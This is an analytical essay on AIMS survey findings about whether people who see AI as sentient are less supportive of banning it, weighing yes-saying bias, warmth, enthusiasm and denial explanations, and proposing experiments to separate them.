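Belief and support are unrelated among the careful respondents, but the full sample shows a gap in support of ten percentage points and a correlation of 0.08, which is statistically significant in a sample of this size. Yes-sayers are about 5% of respondents but a quarter of the people who say AI is sentient. The less common a belief is, the more a few careless answers can distort the results for the people who appear to hold it.

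Five per cent is a reasonable figure to try. Consistent answers to the supplement's paired statements about regulation that slows AI would add up to 8, but the averages added up to 8.30. If the whole excess came from people who strongly agreed with both statements, scoring 14, they would be 5% of the sample. The excess could equally come from a larger number of people with a mild tendency to agree.

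Yes-saying can't explain the negative correlation in the main surveys, but it could make the correlation look weaker than it is. In an extreme case, if 5% of respondents strongly agreed with all three bans and also set the mind perception sliders at 90, the correlation among everyone else would have to be about −0.3 to give the overall figure of −0.12. The real distortion is probably much smaller, since someone who clicks "agree" out of habit may not also drag a slider to the right.

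Random answers weaken any real link and also create a small false negative one. Someone who answers at random will average about 50 on the mind perception sliders, slightly above the actual average of 46.2 in the pooled data, and about 4 on the ban questions, slightly below the actual average of 4.62. Even if 30% of respondents answered at random, the false link would be only about −0.02.

Pauketat and colleagues took some reassurance from the 2021 results because respondents agreed with unfavourable statements about AI, as well as sympathetic ones. Many agreed, for example, that AI is threatening and should be subservient to humans. This is good evidence that people weren't just trying to look compassionate, but it doesn't rule out yes-saying, because people who tend to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern.

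Other AIMS results also fit with some yes-saying. In 2024, respondents from the usual panels scored higher than those from Prolific on all six attitudes that Pauketat and colleagues compared, including moral concern for AI and support for the bans. Differences in demographic traits and experience of AI explained little of this gap. A greater tendency to choose high answers would raise all six scores, although the samples could also differ in their actual views. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who agreed that "Reality matches science fiction" tended to perceive more risk from AI and also to trust it more. People who trust AI more usually perceive less risk from it, but those who agree with most statements would be expected to report both high trust and high risk.

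The supplement's attention check probably didn't catch people who chose "Agree" for everything. The check was an instruction to choose "Agree", hidden in a statement about the history of robots, so they would have passed even without reading it.

The same survey allows a better test. Respondents said whether they had heard of various AI companies, systems and terms, including three that the researchers had invented: Talos Systems, Amari and a "singular classifier". An analyst could exclude everyone who claimed to have heard of two or more of the inventions, then compare support for a ban between people who do and don't say that AI is sentient. If believers were more supportive before the exclusion but not after it, careless agreement would be the likely cause. Support for slowing AI would also be worth comparing, because one of the three statements used to measure it has the opposite wording,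 which cancels some of the effect of agreeing with everything.

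## Why seeing AI as sentient might make people less willing to restrict it

In the main AIMS surveys, people who saw more mind in AI were slightly less supportive of bans. Adjusting for politics and AI exposure weakens that link only a little. Warmth, enthusiasm or denial could explain the rest.

According to the warmth explanation, people who come to see a mind in AI start to like and trust it, so they fear it less and see less need for a ban. Someone who thinks a chatbot cares about them may find it hard to see the same technology as dangerous. If this is right, changing people's beliefs about whether AI has feelings should change how much they trust and fear it, and therefore their views on bans.

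Enthusiasm for AI may explain why people who see it as sentient are less willing to restrict it. A person who loves science fiction and tries every new chatbot may be more inclined both to see AI as sentient and to dislike limits on it. If so, persuading this person that chatbots feel nothing wouldn't make them more supportive of a ban, and the link between seeing AI as sentient and opposing restrictions should disappear among people who are equally enthusiastic about AI.

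The denial explanation reverses cause and effect. In this account, people who already feel threatened by AI deny that it has a mind, perhaps because a machine that can suffer has a claim to be treated well, which would make controlling it harder to justify. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, cite research that connects denying animals' sentience with eating meat and using animals in laboratories. If people treat AI similarly, a frightening news story about AI should lower their ratings of AI minds, but a change in those ratings shouldn't affect their support for a ban.

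### Trust and positive emotions

All three explanations predict that people who see more mind in language models will trust AI more, feel more positive about it and see it as less of a threat, so finding this pattern in the 2023 supplement can't show which explanation is right.

The score for positive emotions combines respect, admiration, compassion, awe, pride and excitement, but the answers about each emotion could be more useful. Compassion makes most sense towards something that can suffer, whereas people can be excited about a new phone. Pauketat and colleagues report that excitement and awe were the strongest of these emotions, which sounds more like enthusiasm than warmth, but they correlated mind perception only with the combined score. If people who think language models have feelings stood out more for compassion than for excitement, that would favour the warmth explanation.

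The trust score has a similar problem because it includes trust in game-playing AI. Someone who trusts chatbots because they seem to have feelings has no obvious reason to trust a chess program more, while an AI enthusiast might well trust both.

Science fiction fans provide some evidence for the enthusiasm explanation. In the supplement, they trusted AI more, felt more positive about it and cared more about its treatment. Pauketat and Anthis analysed answers from 283 Americans on Prolific and found that being a science fiction fan was one of the strongest predictors of seeing a mind in future AI (a standardised coefficient of 0.30). Many presumably became fans long before they had an opinion about language models, so their interest could influence both their view of AI minds and their view of bans. After adjustment for science fiction fandom and other traits, a general liking for technology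 had almost no relationship with seeing a mind in future AI (−0.02), so if enthusiasm explains the link, it is probably enthusiasm for AI in particular.

An experiment also supports part of the warmth explanation. Pauketat and Anthis cite a 2014 study in which anthropomorphism increased people's trust in an autonomous vehicle. However, trusting a car is very different from opposing a ban. In their paper on imagined futures, Pauketat and colleagues also cite studies in which human-like robots, or robots that outperformed humans, made people feel more threatened and more opposed to developing robots.

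### People who use companion chatbots

If seeing a mind in AI makes people warm to it, the effect should be easiest to find among those who treat a chatbot as a friend. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app for creating a chatbot friend or romantic partner, in *Digital Companionship* (2025). All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month.

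| | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say AI is already sentient | 8.9% | 27.7% | – |
| Sentience of their own chatbot | 2.14 | 5.43 | 1.09 |
| Emotional trust in their chatbot | 4.03 | 5.74 | 1.20 |
| Trust in their chatbot's competence | 4.49 | 4.56 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI generally | 4.48 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.41 | 3.85 | −0.26 |
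| Caution, including support for banning sentient AI | 3.90 | 3.12 | −0.45 |

Replika users saw far more sentience in their chatbot and were less cautious about AI, as the warmth explanation predicts. They were also much more willing to confide in their chatbot, but no more willing to rely on its advice about school or work. Colombatto and colleagues similarly found that people who credited ChatGPT with more feelings were slightly less willing to take its advice. If seeing feelings in AI increases trust, it may be the kind people have in a friend rather than an expert.

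Reduced fear doesn't seem to be the main reason that Replika users were less cautious. The gap in perceived threat was small enough to be due to chance. Even if real, the AIMS correlation of 0.47 between threat and the ban index implies that a threat gap of 0.26 standard deviations would go with a caution gap of about 0.12, compared with the actual gap of 0.45. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, but affection may make people reluctant to ban AI even when they still consider it dangerous.

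The main weakness of the comparison is that people chose their own chatbot. Someone who already suspects that AI has feelings has more reason to look for a companion app, and someone who fears AI is unlikely to look for one. This self-selection can create a link as large as the one in AIMS. Given the gaps in the table, perceived sentience and caution would have a correlation of about −0.1 across all 202 participants even if they were unrelated within each group.

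Some alternative explanations are less plausible. The two groups were equally comfortable with technology and had similar politics. Replika users were older (39 on average, compared with 32), but older people in AIMS were slightly more supportive of bans, so age would make Replika users more cautious. However, Replika users also had more positive attitudes towards AI, so enthusiasm could still explain the difference.

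Manoli and colleagues also found that, within each group, people who felt more similar to their chatbot perceived less threat from AI in general. The correlations were −0.25 for ChatGPT users and −0.32 for Replika users. The researchers adjusted for general attitudes to AI, AI literacy and the tendency to see human qualities in machines, so enthusiasm is a less likely explanation. Denial could still explain the correlations, because people who fear AI may not want to see themselves in it. Feeling similar to a chatbot is also different from thinking it is sentient.

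In the researchers' 30 interviews, many users had become deeply attached to their chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Most Replika users in the survey didn't say that AI was already sentient either. People can love a chatbot without believing that it feels anything, so affection might lower support for bans with or without that belief. If so, affection would be a confounder, making some people both more inclined to see feelings in a chatbot and less willing to see AI banned.

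Only 8.9% of ChatGPT users said that AI was already sentient, despite their heavy use. Among the public, the figure was 17% on the usual AIMS panels in 2024 and 11% on Prolific. Talking with AI often doesn't seem to be enough to convince people that it is sentient.

### Do threatened people deny that AI has a mind?

Pauketat and Anthis measured realistic threat, which concerns jobs, resources and safety, and identity threat, which is the sense that machines undermine what makes humans special. If the denial explanation is right, people who feel either kind of threat should see less mind in AI.

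People who felt more realistic threat saw slightly less mind in future AI (−0.10), but this could have been chance. Those who felt more identity threat saw slightly more mind in it (0.13), a result that was statistically significant by itself but not after the researchers corrected for the number of relationships they had tested. The identity threat questions also had a reliability of only 0.50, which means that people who agreed with one often disagreed with another. Pauketat and colleagues later cited the identity threat result as evidence that strong identity threat predicted more mind perception, without mentioning either problem.

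If the positive link with identity threat is real, seeing a mind in AI probably causes the sense of threat. Few people think a calculator challenges what it means to be human, even though it is better than any human at arithmetic, but they might think so of a machine that seems to think and feel. Denial is still possible, because the same person could find the idea of a feeling machine disturbing and later reject it.

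The AIMS measure of perceived threat is closer to realistic threat (expecting AI to cause harm) than to identity threat (fearing for human uniqueness). Its correlation of −0.15 with mind perception is similar to the −0.10 in the smaller study, although that study concerned future AI and adjusted for many other traits. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People who expect AI to harm them may see less mind in it, while people who fear for human uniqueness may see more. An AIMS question about identity threat would help check this.

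Research on substratism, a moral bias against AI because it isn't biological, gives the denial explanation some indirect support. The five studies in *Substratism* found that this bias was correlated with perceived threat from AI, and Pauketat and Anthis found that people with more of it saw less mind in future AI (−0.30). Threat could make people biased against AI, and the bias could lead them to deny that it has a mind. Pauketat and Anthis entered threat and substratism into their regression together, so an effect of threat through substratism wouldn't show up in their figures for threat. But the bias could also come first, or people might consider AI less important because they think it has no mind.

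A straight-line correlation could also miss a curved relationship. Pauketat and Anthis planned to test whether people who feel moderately threatened care most about AI, while people who feel no threat ignore its interests and people who feel very threatened reject them. Identity threat had a curved relationship with four of their measures, including support for AI rights, but realistic threat had no curved relationship with any. They concluded that neither a line nor a curve clearly described how threat relates to moral concern.

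### Is there a trade-off between caution and moral concern?

The Sentience Institute's researchers have suggested that caution about AI may reduce people's moral concern for it. If so, campaigns about the dangers of AI could make people less willing to protect AI that can suffer. Pauketat and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2023 supplement, but note that their data are correlational and call for experiments to test cause and effect.

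Changes between 2021 and 2023 offer limited support. In the 2023 main survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that perceived threat had risen significantly, while support for policies to protect sentient AI had fallen slightly, possibly by chance. Moral concern for specific kinds of AI didn't fall, and concern for animal-like companion robots rose significantly.

Mind perception rose over the same period, which is also hard to reconcile with the simple idea that people fear AI less when they see a mind in it. The increase was clearest for analytical thinking. ChatGPT's release could have made AI seem smarter and more dangerous without persuading many people that it has feelings.

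The regressions in the paper on imagined futures suggest that any trade-off involves fear more than support for bans. After Pauketat and colleagues adjusted for mind perception, perceived threat and other traits, support for the bans no longer predicted whether people thought sentient AI would need advocates or that its welfare would be an important issue. People who felt more threatened were still less likely to think AI would need advocates.

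The same adjustment uncovered a link in the other direction. Among people who saw similar amounts of mind in AI, felt equally threatened and had similar other traits, supporters of the bans were slightly more likely to expect cruelty towards sentient AI (0.05). Some of them may want a ban partly to prevent that cruelty, though the link is tiny and people can expect cruelty without objecting to it.

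People who want control over AI don't necessarily care less about it either. In the supplement, people who thought AI should be subservient to humans were not clearly more or less concerned about its treatment. Pauketat and Anthis also found that people willing to campaign for AI rights tended to be willing to sign a petition protecting humans from harmful AI, the opposite of what they had expected. They suspected that the mixture of questions had confused participants. Some people may also have a habit of agreeing, or be readier than others to sign petitions.

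### Supporting both rights and a ban

In the 2023 AIMS data, 38% of respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI. In that year's main survey, 61.5% supported a global ban on developing it. These percentages add up to just under 100, so they don't strictly prove that anybody held both views. (Adding 38% to the 69.5% who supported the ban in the supplement would be a mistake, because the supplement had different respondents and asked about legal rights for all AI.)

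But roughly one person in five probably supports both legal rights for sentient AI and a ban on creating it. If the two views were unrelated, 23% of people would hold both. If their correlation were −0.14, the same as between the ban index and thinking that AI will need advocates, about 20% would. For nobody to hold both, the correlation would have to be about −0.99, and AIMS has found nothing close to that.

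Supporting both a ban on sentient AI and legal rights for it is consistent, because the ban concerns whether anyone should create it and the rights concern how to treat it if somebody does. A person can want breeders to stop producing dogs that struggle to breathe and also want good veterinary care for the ones already alive. A global ban might also fail, and legal rights would then protect any sentient AI built despite it.

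Taking AI's interests seriously can even be a reason for a ban. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that humans would probably have greater duties to AI they had created than they ordinarily have to human strangers. Anyone who accepts this but doubts that technology companies would fulfil those duties has a reason to oppose creating such AI. Someone more concerned about humans could reach the same conclusion, because machines with legal rights might compete with people for resources or be hard to switch off.

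If some people want a ban because they think AI could suffer, their answers make the correlation between mind perception and support for bans less negative. Warmth, enthusiasm or denial would then have to influence everyone else more strongly to produce the overall correlation of −0.12.

### What adding the word "sentient" does

In a rough comparison using AIMS, support for protections was up to 19 percentage points higher when statements specified that the AI was sentient than when they didn't. The main survey included the word "sentient", and the supplement left it out.

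The word may not explain the whole 19-point difference, since the supplement's different sample and early questions about risk could also have lowered support for protecting AI. Still, the difference is large, and it makes sense that people care more about a machine if they assume it can suffer.

This comparison can't show whether the word "sentient" changes support for restrictions, because the researchers didn't vary it in any of the statements about bans. Both surveys used the word in the statement about banning sentient AI. In the supplement, support was higher for banning sentient AI than for banning AI smarter than humans, but those statements describe different kinds of AI, and only the one about sentient AI specifies a global ban. A better test would be to ask a random half of respondents about a global ban on developing "advanced AI" and the other half about one on developing "advanced,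 sentient AI".

Even that test would show only how survey participants respond when told to assume AI is sentient. Someone who comes to believe it after months of talking to a chatbot may react differently.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish between warmth, enthusiasm and denial by randomly assigning people articles to read, then measuring their views. In the first pair of articles, one would describe an AI as having feelings and the other would describe the same AI as having none. In the second pair, one would describe harm caused by AI and the other an unrelated subject. In the third, one would describe AI's impressive achievements without mentioning minds, and the other another unrelated subject.

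| Article | Warmth predicts | Enthusiasm predicts | Denial predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has feelings | Less support for bans | No change in support for bans | No change in support for bans |
| AI causes harm | No change in perceived feelings | No change in perceived feelings | AI seems to have fewer feelings |
| AI achieves impressive things | No change in perceived feelings | AI seems to have more feelings, and support for bans falls | No change in perceived feelings, unless AI seems less threatening |

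If more than one explanation is partly right, several of the predicted changes could appear. The researchers would also need to measure how much people trust AI and how threatened they feel by it after reading each article. For example, if an article about AI's achievements made people feel safer, both enthusiasm and denial could explain why they then attributed more feelings to AI.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did. Readers who learn that an AI has feelings may assume that it also acts on its own, so both articles about feelings should state how much autonomy the AI has and describe it as equally capable and friendly.

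A convincing experiment would have to be large. Suppose the whole correlation of −0.12 reflects an effect of mind perception on support for bans. An article that raised mind perception by one standard deviation, or about 24 points out of 100, would then lower the ban index by about 0.2 points on its 1-to-7 scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group. If the article raised mind perception half as much, they would need about 4,400. A small experiment that found no change in support for bans would therefore be weak evidence against the warmth explanation.

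Reading about a fictional AI may also do little to change someone's view of AI in general. A more realistic study would randomly assign people to use one of two equally friendly chatbots for a month, one that talked about having feelings and one that said it had none. Measuring people's views before and after would show whether those who came to see feelings in their chatbot also became less supportive of bans. Random assignment would avoid the self-selection problem in comparisons between Replika and ChatGPT users.

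Interviewing the same AIMS respondents twice, several months apart, would be cheaper. If people who initially saw more mind in AI later became less supportive of bans, that would favour the warmth explanation over denial. If people who initially felt more threatened later saw less mind in AI, that would favour the denial explanation. Repeated interviews couldn't rule out the enthusiasm explanation as easily, because a person's growing interest in AI might change their view of its mind first and their view of bans later.
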